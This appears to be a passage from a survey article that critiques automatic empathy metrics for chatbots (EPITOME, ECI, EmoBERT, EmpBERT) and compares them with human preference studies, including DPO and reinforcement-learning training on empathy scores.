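Their human study was much larger than Lee and colleagues', with 1,620 rated samples in 108 batches of 15. Raters scored how well each reply showed an understanding of the emotion and suited the situation, and how natural and engaging it was. The researchers decided against A/B tests because they expected people to choose the longer of two similar replies.

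The last column shows how much higher people rated the original model than each alternative, as a range over the four questions. The unit is Cohen's d, the difference in average rating divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Source of replies | Average DIFF-EPITOME | diff-ER | diff-EX | diff-IP | Original model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
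| Original model | 1.055 | 1.120 | 1.441 | 0.603 | – |
| Original model, shorter replies | 0.786 | 1.090 | 0.660 | 0.613 | 0.30–0.45 |
| After imitation | 0.773 | 0.945 | 0.647 | 0.726 | 0.42–0.72 |
| After both stages | 0.701 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 0.796 | 0.17–0.70 |
| Recorded human replies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.47–0.88 |

The original model ranks last on the metric, but the raters ranked it first. The recorded replies have a perfect score by definition, yet the raters favoured the original model over them by a wider margin than over most of the alternatives. The second stage of training improved on imitation alone by both measures, but the raters saw only a small improvement (0 to 0.25).

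Both stages used the crowdworkers' recorded replies as their target, and the researchers also used DIFF-EPITOME to choose between versions of the model during training. The model was therefore likely to score well whether or not people would like its replies. Resembling the crowdworkers' replies is a doubtful goal if raters have a low opinion of them.

The average can depend heavily on one mechanism. Asking the original model for shorter replies improved its average from 1.055 to 0.786, and nearly all of the improvement came from explorations. The model had presumably been asking questions where the crowdworkers asked none, and shorter replies left less room for questions. Raters still preferred the longer replies.

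### A classifier that lost its middle level

Researchers often retrain the EPITOME classifiers from the published code, and the retrained versions can differ from the originals. *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, August 2026) reports an unusually detailed check of one retrained classifier. Jisun used it to test whether changing a language model's internal activations makes its replies more empathetic. The classifier was trained on the Reddit pairs, with 617 held back for testing.

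| | Emotional reactions | Interpretations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.1% | 82.2% |
| F1 for level 0 | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| F1 for level 1 | 0.684 | 0.000 |
| F1 for level 2 | 0.678 | 0.822 |
| Macro F1 (average of the three) | 0.738 | 0.558 |
| Errors of two whole levels | 8 | 87 |

The interpretation classifier never predicted level 1 (a weak interpretation). This hardly affected its accuracy, because only 23 of the 617 test replies had that label. The label is just as rare in the Reddit data as a whole (115 of 3,081), so the classifier had few examples to learn from. The original classifier may have had a milder form of the problem, since its macro F1 for interpretations on Reddit was only 0.626 despite 84% accuracy.

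A missing middle level can distort a comparison between chatbots. Suppose chatbot A gives every speaker a weak interpretation, while chatbot B gives half of them a strong one and the rest none. Both should average 1. The classifier can score B roughly correctly, but it has to give each of A's replies either 0 or 2. In Jisun's test, it scored 10 of the 23 weak interpretations as 0 and 13 as 2. If A always says "I understand how you feel", most of its replies will probably get the same score, and its average will be close to either 0 or 2. A could then look much worse or much better than B because of one phrase, and testing more replies would not correct the error.

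DIFF-EPITOME magnifies the error by squaring it. If a chatbot offers a weak interpretation where the recorded listener offered none, the penalty should be 1 point, but with this classifier it is either 0 or 4.

Jisun also tested whether the classifier can detect small differences in understanding. The replies in each of 16 pairs differed only in the middle, where one named the person's specific experience and the other acknowledged it in general terms. The classifier scored the specific reply higher in 11 pairs, which is not significantly better than chance. Six volunteers did no better, choosing the specific reply in 21 of 47 judgements. Either understanding is hard to detect in such short texts, or the pairs didn't differ as clearly as Jisun intended.

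The emotional-reaction classifier is more dependable as a measure of wording. It clearly separated replies to emotional prompts from replies to factual ones, even when Jisun replaced the prompt with a placeholder. Changing the activations of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, raised its emotional-reaction score by 0.29. When the volunteers compared eight pairs of replies from before and after the change, they chose the original 16 times and the changed version 13 times, and called the two the same 19 times. But they had failed to pick out the warmer reply in pairs that Jisun had written to differ in warmth, so their answers don't show that the change was imperceptible.

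Some papers in 2026 still report these scores without human ratings. *RE-LLM* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that replies to speech and evaluates its empathy by emotional reactions and explorations. It leaves out interpretations, which has the weakest classifier but is the mechanism closest to understanding. On one dataset the model averages 1.85 out of 2 for emotional reactions, which leaves little room to distinguish good replies from better ones.

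Their printed examples suggest how models reach such scores. All nine replies begin with "I'm sorry" and score 2 for emotional reaction. One answers a sad-sounding "Why should I purchase my own?" with sympathy about "the prospect of purchasing your own item". Another, a long, supportive message, scores 0 for exploration because, as Chen and colleagues note, it contains no clear question.

### Why expressed and perceived empathy differ

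Better classifiers can reduce some of these errors, although even a perfect EPITOME classifier would measure only what a reply expresses. On the Reddit part of the EPITOME data, Xu and Jiang raised the average macro F1 from 71.4 with the original design to 77.0 with a 3-billion-parameter model. The 2023 version of GPT-4 reached only 45.4 when they prompted it with the definitions. Researchers now use much stronger LLM judges with the same rubric, as well as newer trained evaluators.

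Xu and Jiang's customer-support data shows how that differs from what people perceive. The table gives average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, for messages with and without a given intention. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Intention | Closest EPITOME mechanism | Perceived understanding | Perceived sympathy | Perceived helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for details | Exploration | 3.95 / 3.95 | 3.07 / 3.08 | 3.89 / 3.86 |
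| Show awareness of the problem | Interpretation | 4.03 / 3.91* | 3.12 / 3.06* | 3.92 / 3.84* |
| Express sympathy | Emotional reaction | 4.01 / 3.94* | 3.48 / 3.04* | 3.87 / 3.86 |
| Explain | None | 4.08 / 3.95* | 3.03 / 3.08 | 4.07 / 3.86* |

Asking for details did not significantly change any of these ratings, although EPITOME could count such a question as an exploration. Explanations made the agent seem more understanding and helpful, but EPITOME gives no credit for facts. Showing awareness of the problem raised all three ratings slightly.

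Xu and Jiang attribute such differences to the roles of the two people. A clarifying question may feel empathetic from a therapist but neutral from a customer-support agent, who needs the answer to do the job. A classifier given the same words produces the same score in both cases. Sharma and colleagues measured expressed empathy partly because asking people in distress to rate replies carries ethical risks, and partly because psychotherapy research has linked expressed empathy to good outcomes.

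### Evidence in favour of learned empathy scores

Some learned scores do correlate with human ratings. In *EMP-EVAL*, Amjad, Zeeshan and Beg (2023) extended the EPITOME data with replies that encourage, acknowledge or show appreciation, which the original classifiers tended to miss. This could help with scoring replies to good news, such as "I think that is a lovely thing". Their metric adds up weighted classifier scores and lowers the total when it detects an emotion they consider unempathetic. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.72 with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

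The correlation of 0.72 reported by Amjad and colleagues is high, but the paper doesn't state how many people rated how many replies. The systems also ranged from ELIZA, a rule-based program from 1966, to GPT-3, and a high correlation is easier to get when quality varies that much. Amjad and colleagues compare their result with correlations of 0.51 to 0.54 from a 2022 competition, but that competition was about reactions to news stories, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

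*EMPATH* (Rao, Liang and Jiang, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It is unrelated to the crisis-counselling study of the same name. It combines trained classifiers, language models and older dialogue metrics with a new measure of whether a reply's emotional tone suits the context. If the user expresses joy, for instance, a cheerful reply should rank higher. This measure addresses the weakness that the example about God exposed. The method first adds the components that correlate least with one another, so that each contributes something new, and it needs no human labels to combine them.

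To test whether the method generalises, the researchers ran it on the EmpatheticExchanges dataset, where its scores correlated with the empathy labels at 0.486. The winner of a 2024 competition reached 0.407, and the difference is statistically significant. If scores and labels both followed a normal distribution, the metric would put about 66% of random pairs of replies in the right order, compared with 63% for the earlier winner and 50% for guessing.

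## BERTScore made sensitive to emotion: the ER-EDF validation

Papers that introduce an empathy metric rarely check it against people's choices. *ER-EDF*, published in September 2026, tests three of its own metrics this way. One is a word-list score, and the other two are versions of BERTScore that focus on emotion. The researchers consider all three valid because each agreed with people in more than 68% of comparisons. But people preferred the same system about 80% of the time, so a rule that always picks that system would probably have agreed with them at least as often as the metrics did.

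### References from an empathy-tuned model

ER-EDF is also the name of the paper's proposed method for language models that take speech as input. A classifier labels the emotion in the speaker's voice, a fixed table converts the label into a strategy, and the model's prompt includes an instruction to follow that strategy. For example, the strategy for an angry speaker is to calm things down, and for a happy speaker it is to share the joy. The researchers tested the method on five models. The baseline for each was the same model with only an instruction to give a natural, empathetic reply.

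The conversations come from MELD, a dataset of dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, and IEMOCAP, in which ten actors perform dialogues in pairs. The next line in these conversations is often a poor example of empathy. In one dialogue printed in the paper, it is apparently "How am I supposed to get an ID without an ID?" The researchers therefore had a version of Llama 3.1, fine-tuned for psychological support, write two new references for every turn, one meant to continue the conversation naturally and the other to be strongly empathetic. Nine annotators ranked the new references against the original lines for 77 dialogues and preferred the new ones between 84% and 88% of the time.

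These references avoid the problem of the crowdworker who typed only "nice", but the prompts used to generate them overlap with ER-EDF's instructions. For MELD, the prompt for strongly empathetic references told the model to acknowledge the speaker's emotion, validate it and add a next step, such as a gentle question. ER-EDF's strategy for a sad speaker includes nearly the same steps, and the baseline prompt includes none of them. A similarity metric will therefore tend to favour ER-EDF. If people also like such replies, the metric's scores will match their preferences even if it doesn't measure empathy.

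Even BLEU and ROUGE rose with ER-EDF in nearly every comparison. The paper doesn't report how often these metrics or standard BERTScore agreed with the annotators, so it can't show that focusing on emotion improved BERTScore.

### A word list built from reactions to the news

The Empathy-Concern Index (ECI) is supposed to measure how much a reply expresses concern for the other person, as opposed to the replier's own distress. Its base score is:

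S = (1/N) × Σᵢ (e(wᵢ) − d(wᵢ))

N is the number of words in the reply, and e and d are each word's empathy and distress scores, rescaled from 0 to 1. Words that aren't on the list add nothing to the sum but still count towards N.

The list, from *Learning Word Ratings for Empathy and Distress from Document-Level User Responses* (Sedoc, Buechel and colleagues, 2019), gives each of its 9,356 words two scores from 1 to 7. The last column below shows what a word adds to the sum if the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

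| Word | Empathy | Distress | Added to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| lakota | 6.70 | 4.88 | +0.30 |
| healing | 6.60 | 4.90 | +0.28 |
| dunno | 1.31 | 1.05 | +0.04 |
| joke | 1.10 | 1.52 | −0.07 |
| worrying | 1.10 | 3.93 | −0.47 |

The word "worrying" lowers the score far more than "joke" does, and "dunno" raises it slightly, even though "That sounds worrying" would be a sensible reply to someone who is afraid. In a ten-word reply, a single "worrying" lowers the score by about 0.047, whereas the largest average difference in ECI between ER-EDF and a baseline was 0.0105.

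The scores look odd because they come from people's ratings of their reactions to news stories, not from ratings of individual words. In *Modeling Empathy and Distress in Reaction to News Stories*, Buechel, Buffone and colleagues (2018) had 403 people each read five news stories chosen to evoke empathy. After each story, the readers rated how strongly they felt emotions such as "tender" (empathy) or "disturbed" (distress), then wrote a message describing their reaction as they would to friends. Sedoc and colleagues trained a neural network to predict these ratings from the average of the word vectors in a message. They then gave the network one word at a time and used its prediction as the word's score. "Lakota", the name of a Native American people, presumably scores high because a story about their hardship moved readers.

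The list therefore reflects how people write to friends about a stranger's suffering, whereas a chatbot has to address the person who is suffering. It is also of little use for judging responses to good news, because Buechel and colleagues deliberately studied reactions to need and suffering. ECI therefore has no sound basis for scoring one of ER-EDF's strategies, sharing someone's joy.

Outside the news data, the evidence for the list is weak. When Sedoc and colleagues averaged the empathy scores of the words in 2,405 people's Facebook posts, the result correlated at only 0.18 with those people's answers to an empathy questionnaire. This is a hard test because the questionnaire measured a lasting trait, while the list captures momentary feelings. But other empathy data transfers poorly too. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2025) trained models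 on one of 18 empathy-related tasks, including the news reactions, before training them on another. The extra training seldom helped significantly and did significant harm more often.

Word lists also ignore how a sentence uses a word. In *Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors*, the 2015 version of *Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count* (LIWC), a widely used program that counts words by category, marked 6.1% of words as emotional, while human coders marked 1.8%. The two measures still correlated at 0.55, so a list can give a rough idea of how emotional a text is even when it flags far too many words.

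A chatbot can exploit a list by inserting the right words. *Towards a Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Empathetic Conversational Systems* (2024) proposes a word-list score for empathy but recommends checking first whether the reply is relevant. ECI adds three penalties to the base score:

ECI = S − |S| × (1 − P_rep × P_len × P_ctx)

Each P is 1 when there is nothing to penalise and falls towards 0 otherwise. P_rep penalises repeating words on the list. P_len penalises long replies, starting at about 23 words for an angry speaker and 18 for a neutral one. P_ctx penalises replies whose wording is more empathetic than the speaker's emotion label seems to warrant. The researchers set all the thresholds by hand. None of the penalties compares the reply with what the speaker said, so ECI can't detect sympathy about the wrong thing.

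### Two changes to BERTScore

EmoBERT uses the same word list as a filter and computes BERTScore only on the emotion-related words in the reply and the reference. If both express concern in different words, the score can reflect that similarity without counting differences in the rest of the sentence. But the list also contains everyday words such as "anything" and "always", so the score depends heavily on which words pass the filter, and the paper gives no cut-off.

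The five models' average EmoBERT scores range from −0.02 to 0.13. The rescaling that Zhang and colleagues suggested for BERTScore would explain such low values.

EmpBERT keeps all the words but takes its vectors from EmoBERTa instead of BERT. Kim and Vossen (2021) built EmoBERTa by training RoBERTa to label the current speaker's emotion in MELD and IEMOCAP, the two datasets that ER-EDF uses. Its vectors should therefore separate angry lines from sad ones, but this may not help much with replies, because a comforting reply and a dismissive one can both sound calm.

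### The agreement figures and the base rate

For the human comparison, six annotators made 240 judgements. For each one, they listened to a dialogue, read two replies from the same model, and chose the more empathetic reply. One reply was generated with the baseline prompt and the other with ER-EDF. The annotators chose the ER-EDF reply 79.1% of the time on MELD and 82.3% on IEMOCAP, averaged over the five models.

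The first three rows of the table show how often each metric favoured the reply that people chose. The last row shows how often a rule that always picks ER-EDF would match people's choices, if the agreement figures come from these same comparisons.

| | MELD | IEMOCAP | Both | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoBERT | 69.3% | 81.8% | 75.5% | 0.223 |
| EmpBERT | 68.3% | 81.8% | 75.0% | 0.131 |
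| ECI | 59.4% | 77.8% | 68.5% | 0.035 |
| Always ER-EDF | 79.1% | 82.3% | about 80% | – |

The rule beats all three metrics by about ten points or more on MELD and roughly matches the two BERTScore variants on IEMOCAP. An agreement rate of 75% therefore doesn't show that a metric can recognise the more empathetic reply.

The paper doesn't state outright that both calculations used the same pairs, but it describes only one survey in which people chose between two replies. The agreement percentages fit 101 judgements on MELD and 99 on IEMOCAP, so the researchers may have left out 40 of the 240. If about 80% of all 240 favoured ER-EDF, and all 40 missing judgements did too, the rule would still be right in about 76% of the remaining 200, no worse than EmoBERT.

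EmpBERT could agree with people in 75% of comparisons and still miss most of the cases in which they preferred the baseline. Suppose people and EmpBERT each favoured ER-EDF in 160 of 200 comparisons. To agree on 150, both would have to favour ER-EDF in the same 135 comparisons and the baseline in the same 15. EmpBERT would then have missed 25 of the 40 cases in which people preferred the baseline, and Cohen's kappa would be only 0.22. The paper doesn't report how often each metric favoured ER-EDF, so the real breakdown could be better or worse.

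Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend calculating accuracy separately for each kind of case and averaging the results. A rule that always gives the same answer then scores 50%, and EmpBERT in the invented example scores 61%. They consider plain accuracy suitable for pairwise comparisons, where the labels are naturally balanced. The labels "left" and "right" are balanced if the replies appear in random order, but when one system wins most of the time, a metric can still score well by detecting that system's style.

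In one pair of replies shown to the annotators, one listener says they weren't there and asks what the speaker thought, while the other says sorry and asks what happened. A program looking for the word "sorry" would pick the second. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, found that shortcuts like this can account for impressive results. On one dialogue dataset, reply length and perplexity combined matched human ratings better than any of the trained metrics they tested. In a separate test on summaries, a metric for factual accuracy ranked 80% of all system pairs correctly, but only 38% of pairs among the best systems, which all copied little from the source.

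Translation researchers use deliberately limited metrics as controls. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) includes "sentinel" metrics that receive only part of the input, such as the translation without the original. Sentinels should rank near the bottom, but the translation-only one ranked anywhere from 6th to 16th, depending on the statistic used to measure agreement. A rule that always picks ER-EDF is the equivalent control here.

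Better test pairs also make it harder for automatic evaluators to rely on shortcuts. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) generated empathetic and non-empathetic answers with similar length and content, so length was not much of a clue. Three to five people rated each answer for empathy, and the evaluators had to pick the higher-rated answer in each pair.

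### Why high agreement can go with a low tau

All three tau-b values are much lower than one would expect from the agreement rates, partly because tau-b also depends on the size of the metric's margin. Five invented comparisons show how much the two statistics can differ.

| Metric's margin for ER-EDF | People chose |
|---|---|
| +0.06 | ER-EDF |
| +0.05 | ER-EDF |
| +0.04 | Baseline |
| +0.02 | ER-EDF |
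| +0.01 | ER-EDF |

The metric scores ER-EDF higher in all five comparisons, and people prefer ER-EDF in four of them. In the comparison where people prefer the other system, the metric's margin is larger than two of the others and smaller than two, so tau is 0. The size of the margin therefore gives no indication of how likely people are to agree with the metric.

Tau-b also has a lower maximum when one system wins most of the time. If ER-EDF wins 160 of 200 choices, even a metric whose margins perfectly separate ER-EDF's wins from its losses gets only 0.57. On that basis, the reported values imply that EmoBERT would give ER-EDF a larger margin in a comparison ER-EDF won than in one it lost about 70% of the time. The figure is about 62% for EmpBERT and 53% for ECI, while guessing would give 50%. These percentages assume that each margin is ER-EDF's score minus the baseline's.

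EmoBERT's tau is statistically significant, so the metric seems to contain some information beyond the base rate. ECI's tau is close to what chance would produce, even though ECI agreed with people in 68.5% of comparisons.

In translation, a larger score margin does make a metric more trustworthy. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) found that a system needs a lead of about 1.3 BLEU points for a 70% chance that people also prefer it, and 3.5 points for 80%. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* gives a metric less credit for strongly favouring one system when people are nearly undecided, even if it picks the system they prefer.

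### One model at a time

The next table shows how much ER-EDF changed the scores of each model, with the share of judgements in which people preferred it.

| Model | ECI, MELD | EmoBERT, MELD | People, MELD | EmoBERT, IEMOCAP | People, IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | +0.0064 | +0.0309 | 100% | +0.0346 | 100% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | −0.0024 | +0.0384 | 90.9% | +0.0682 | 90.9% |
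| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.0051 | +0.0224 | 83.3% | +0.0659 | 72.7% |
| Megrez-3B-Omni | +0.0016 | +0.0186 | 66.7% | +0.0487 | 72.7% |
| MiDashengLM-7B | +0.0013 | +0.0161 | 54.5% | +0.0410 | 75.0% |

In all ten cases, EmoBERT rises and people prefer ER-EDF. On MELD, the size of the rise also follows human preference closely, with only the top two models in the wrong order. It doesn't on IEMOCAP, where Audio Flamingo 3 has the smallest rise although people prefer its new replies every time.

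In one case, ECI moved in the opposite direction to human preference. For Step-Audio 2 mini on MELD, it fell from 0.0311 to 0.0287, while annotators preferred the new replies 90.9% of the time. There were probably few judgements, since 10 out of 11 gives 90.9%, but such a lopsided result is unlikely to be chance. The baseline replies may have lost because they were repetitive. On a measure of word variety within each reply, this baseline scored 0.883 on MELD, against at least 0.96 for the other four, and ER-EDF raised it to 0.932. ECI penalises repetition only of words on its list, and this penalty evidently wasn't enough to give the new replies the higher score.

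Megrez's baseline has a higher ECI on MELD than Gemma with ER-EDF (0.0358 against 0.0283), but the study can't show whether people would prefer the baseline's replies, because the annotators never compared replies from different models.

### Emotion labels without a strategy

The researchers also removed parts of ER-EDF from Audio Flamingo 3 to find out which ones mattered. One version received the emotion label but no instructions on how to respond, while another received the instructions but had to infer the emotion from the audio. The table shows both versions' EmoBERT scores.

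| Version | IEMOCAP | MELD |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.0224 | 0.0003 |
| Emotion label only | −0.0225 | −0.0005 |
| Strategy instructions only | 0.0011 | 0.0254 |
| Both (ER-EDF) | 0.0122 | 0.0312 |
| Both, with correct labels | 0.0070 | 0.0314 |

The instructions alone accounted for most of the improvement, and the label alone made practically no difference. Replacing the classifier's predictions with the dataset's own labels barely changed the scores either. This may be partly because the strategies are broad. For instance, anger and fear lead to the same strategy, so confusing the two doesn't change it.

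A model plausibly gains little from an emotion label without instructions on how to respond to that emotion, but the evidence for this comes entirely from the paper's own metrics. The strategy instructions resemble those behind the references, so adding them would probably raise EmoBERT scores whether or not people noticed an improvement. With this model, annotators preferred the full version to the baseline every time, but they did not compare it with the version that had only the emotion label.

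## Training a model on empathy metrics: higher scores, no preference gain

Researchers can also train a model to score higher on an empathy metric, then ask people whether they prefer the new replies. In *What Makes an LLM Response Read as Empathic?* (2026), the training raised the scores, but people showed no reliable preference for the new replies.

### Four scores, three near their maximum

The study scored replies from five language models on specificity, emotional reflection, affective word choice and diversity. Emotional reflection means explicitly acknowledging the speaker's feelings and mirroring them. The other three scores clustered near their maximum, so reflection was the only one with much room to improve.

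*A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems* (Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2024) covers the same four qualities. The newer study's measures may differ in detail, but the 2024 versions show what such scores can capture.

| Quality | How the 2024 paper measured it |
|---|---|
| Specificity | How rare the reply's words are in general |
| Reflection | A model that scores how well counsellors reflect what clients tell them |
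| Word choice | How close the reply's words are to the speaker's in emotional intensity, pleasantness and arousal, according to a word list |
| Diversity | How seldom a system's replies share the same wording from the start |

The paper found in 2024 that recent systems lacked specificity, reflection and diversity. If the scores are comparable, newer models no longer had two of these three weaknesses even before anyone trained them on the metrics.

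A composite score doesn't show when most of the remaining room for improvement is in one component. Suppose the composite is a plain average, with three scores at 0.95 and reflection at 0.55, which gives 0.85. Raising reflection to 0.75 lifts the composite to 0.90, while perfecting the other three would add less than 0.04. A higher composite would then mostly reflect a higher reflection score, and people would have to notice and value that one change to prefer the new responses.

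### Direct preference optimisation

The researchers trained for reflection with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example consists of a context x, a preferred reply y₊ and a rejected reply y₋. DPO makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the original model, by minimising this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x))])

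π is the probability of a reply under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the frozen copy. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

The method works the same way wherever the preferences come from. A model trained on replies that people preferred learns what those people like, while a model trained on pairs that researchers chose to favour reflection learns to reflect more, even when a person would have picked the other reply.

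### What a null result can exclude

A study can fail to find a preference because people are evenly split or because it is too small. The table shows what studies of different sizes can detect with an exact binomial test at the 5% level, excluding ties.

| Decisive comparisons | Wins needed for significance | 95% interval after an even split | Chance of detecting a true 60% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
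| 50 | 33 | 36–64% | 24% |
| 100 | 61 | 40–60% | 46% |
| 400 | 221 | 45–55% | 98% |

According to Sotolar and colleagues, studies in this field usually sample 100 to 150 replies per model. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation*, a typical example, decides each of its 100 pairs by majority vote and drops the ties before testing. If 30 pairs were tied, one system would have to win 44 of the other 70 for a significant result. A test of that size can rule out a strong preference, such as a 70% win rate, but it would fail to detect a true 60% win rate more than half the time.

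*What Makes an LLM Response Read as Empathic?* suggests that the training preserved perceived quality without improving it. An even split over 100 decisive comparisons would be consistent with that, but also with a modest improvement or decline. To show that quality stayed the same, a study needs a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that matters.

The paper attributes the gap between scores and preferences to the metrics' limited coverage. They measure aspects of an empathic reply that training can improve, but people also respond to other cues. Jin and colleagues similarly treat their own automatic scores as diagnostics, not as substitutes for human preference.

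### From poor to good, and from good to better

Such a result is also to be expected if a score keeps rising after preference levels off. Suppose someone has been turned down for a job after three interviews. One reply asks whether they have updated their CV. A second says, "Three interviews and then a no. That must be so disappointing." A third repeats the second and adds, "I can hear how disappointed you are, and it makes sense that you feel let down." A reflection score could easily rank the third reply highest. Most people would presumably prefer the second reply to the first, but they may see no benefit in hearing about their disappointment twice.

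A simple model shows how this affects training. Let a reply's score be its true quality plus an error that is unrelated to quality, with both normally distributed. If two replies differ by d points on the metric, their expected difference in quality is:

d × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality has a standard deviation of 2 and the metric's error has a standard deviation of 1, quality accounts for 4/5 of the variance in scores, and a one-point lead on the metric corresponds on average to a 0.8-point lead in quality. If all the replies come from capable models and the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.5, that fraction drops to 0.25/1.25, and the same lead corresponds to only 0.2 points. The metric is as accurate as before, but most of the variation in its scores now comes from error.

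Training with DPO on pairs chosen by such a metric therefore mainly teaches the model to raise its score. In practice, the metric's errors are systematic. They come from features such as extra sentences about feelings, which a model can learn to produce every time. The coherence scores that Deriu and colleagues used as rewards failed more severely, but that training also amplified whatever the metric rewarded.

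### A template that people like

Language models may already produce most of what these metrics reward. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, April 2026) analysed 3,265 AI replies and 1,290 human ones to people seeking support on Reddit. The researchers divided the replies into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing, giving advice and asking a question, then searched for sequences of tactics that fitted as many replies as possible.

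Most AI replies fitted one template. It starts with an optional expression of emotion, followed by paraphrasing and validation in any order. Advice and information follow, linked back to the person's situation. The rest alternates between encouragement or validation and more advice. In one example, a person describes rage and self-harm while playing a game. GPT-4 Turbo's reply expresses sorrow, restates the problem, describes the person's passion as understandable, and suggests time limits and breathing exercises. The template covers 81% of that reply.

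The table covers the first part of the study, the only part with empathy ratings. Five hundred people rated the replies for empathy from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

| Writer | Replies that fit the template | Tactics per reply | Words per reply | Empathy rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40.3% | 12.2 | 234 | 3.71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2% | 15.9 | 234 | 4.18 |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.1% | 10.5 | 147 | 4.14 |
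| Qwen 2.5 | 90.1% | 10.9 | 166 | 4.20 |

A metric that only checked for the template would rank all three models above the human writers, as the raters did. Its tau over the four writers would be fairly high, at 0.67, but all the reliable agreement comes from the three pairs that compare a model with the humans. The models' ratings differ by at most 0.06, and each has a margin of error of about 0.11, so the raters didn't distinguish between the models. A metric that counted tactics would put GPT-4 Turbo far ahead of Llama, even though their ratings are nearly the same.

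When two AI systems both follow the template, a metric that rewards it does little to predict which one people will prefer. Paraphrasing, which includes telling people what they seem to feel, occurs in at least 97% of the AI replies in the table. If the models in the DPO study resemble those in the table, the study compared two systems that both follow the template. Its low reflection scores could be explained by replies that contain one sentence that satisfies a reader but score low on a metric that rewards more explicit reflection. The score would then have room to rise where people saw little need for improvement.

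The template study's ratings compare writers, so they can't show that people like the template itself. The instructions also differed. The models had to write as peer supporters and the people as close friends, a role that may call for less validation and more variety. Length probably doesn't explain the models' higher ratings, because the human replies were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's and longer than those of the other two models.

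The search for the template used the same replies the table describes, which could have inflated the fit. The template still fitted between 60% and 83% of a second set of replies, from newer versions of the models. It fitted only 6.4% of the top-voted Reddit comments that served as the human replies this time. Of those commenters, 68% talked about their own experiences, a tactic the template doesn't include.

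### Repetition that raters of single replies don't see

Gueorguieva and colleagues expect readers to notice the template only after seeing it several times. Someone who rates one reply at a time can't tell that the next hundred begin the same way, so a diversity metric and a human rating can disagree without either being wrong.

For example, Sotolar and colleagues trained a model for empathy and measured specificity and diversity with the 2024 methods, in addition to the EPITOME-based scores. The last column counts the different first words in each system's replies across about 2,540 test conversations.

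| Source of replies | Specificity | Different opening words |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 31 |
| Original model, shorter replies | 0.26 | 35 |
| After imitation | 0.22 | 48 |
| After imitation and DPO | 0.29 | 256 |
| Recorded human replies | 0.30 | 370 |

DPO made the replies much more varied and restored most of the specificity that imitation had removed. But raters liked the original model best, though it used the fewest different openings, and gave low ratings to the recorded human replies, which used the most. The two sources were equally specific, so neither variety nor specificity matched the ratings.

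*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) measures repetition within conversations using a "stickiness" score, the probability that a tactic used in one turn reappears in the supporter's next turn. The score was 0.27 for human supporters and between 0.50 and 0.56 for three older language models. BERTScore between consecutive turns was nearly the same for people (0.87) and the models (0.86), so it did not reflect the models' greater repetition.

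Part of the gap in stickiness arises because a reply with more tactics is more likely to share some with the next one by chance. In a related experiment, human replies averaged two of the ten tactics, and replies from a small Qwen model averaged 4.5. If the tactics in each reply were random, with all ten equally common, stickiness would be about 0.20 for the people and 0.45 for the model. But the repetition may matter to users, who were somewhat less willing to return when stickiness was higher (a rank correlation of −0.29).

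### Training that people did prefer

Training on empathy rewards does not always leave people indifferent. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on situations from EmpatheticDialogues. An LLM judge scored how well the model's analysis understood the speaker, how well the reply expressed that understanding, and how the speaker would probably receive it. The reward combines the three scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as a harmonic mean:

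reward = 3 / (1/understanding + 1/expression + 1/reception)

With a harmonic mean, high scores can't easily make up for a low one. If expression and reception are both 1 but understanding is 0.25, the reward is 0.5, while an ordinary average would be 0.75. A fourth score subtracts points for flattery, repetition and other weaknesses in the conversation.

In a blinded study, 68 participants chose the more empathetic of two replies, apparently without the option of a tie. They chose the trained model's reply over the original model's in 62.5% of comparisons on EmpatheticDialogues and 68.8% on EQ-Bench3, which tests models on difficult social situations. The first figure has a margin of error of 9.7 points, which is consistent with about 96 comparisons, so the result is positive but imprecise.

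The more demanding test compared PERM with the same base model trained on a general reward model, which predicts what people like in chatbot replies. On EQ-Bench3, people found PERM more empathetic in 66.7% of choices. On EmpatheticDialogues, the split was 50–50 (±10.3 points), so the empathy reward brought no detectable gain in perceived empathy over the general one, although people still thought PERM's replies handled the situation better (61.1%). Everyday conversations may leave less room for one good model to outdo another than a family conflict does.

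The scores on EQ-Bench3, which come from an LLM judge, also show smaller gains for models that start out better.

| Base model | Before training | After training | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.8 | 63.3 | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 66.6 | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.1 | 85.7 | 3.1% |

The scale ends at 100, so Qwen3 had less room to improve. The human preferences apparently come from comparisons between versions of Qwen2.5, and people might have found it harder to tell the two versions of Qwen3 apart.

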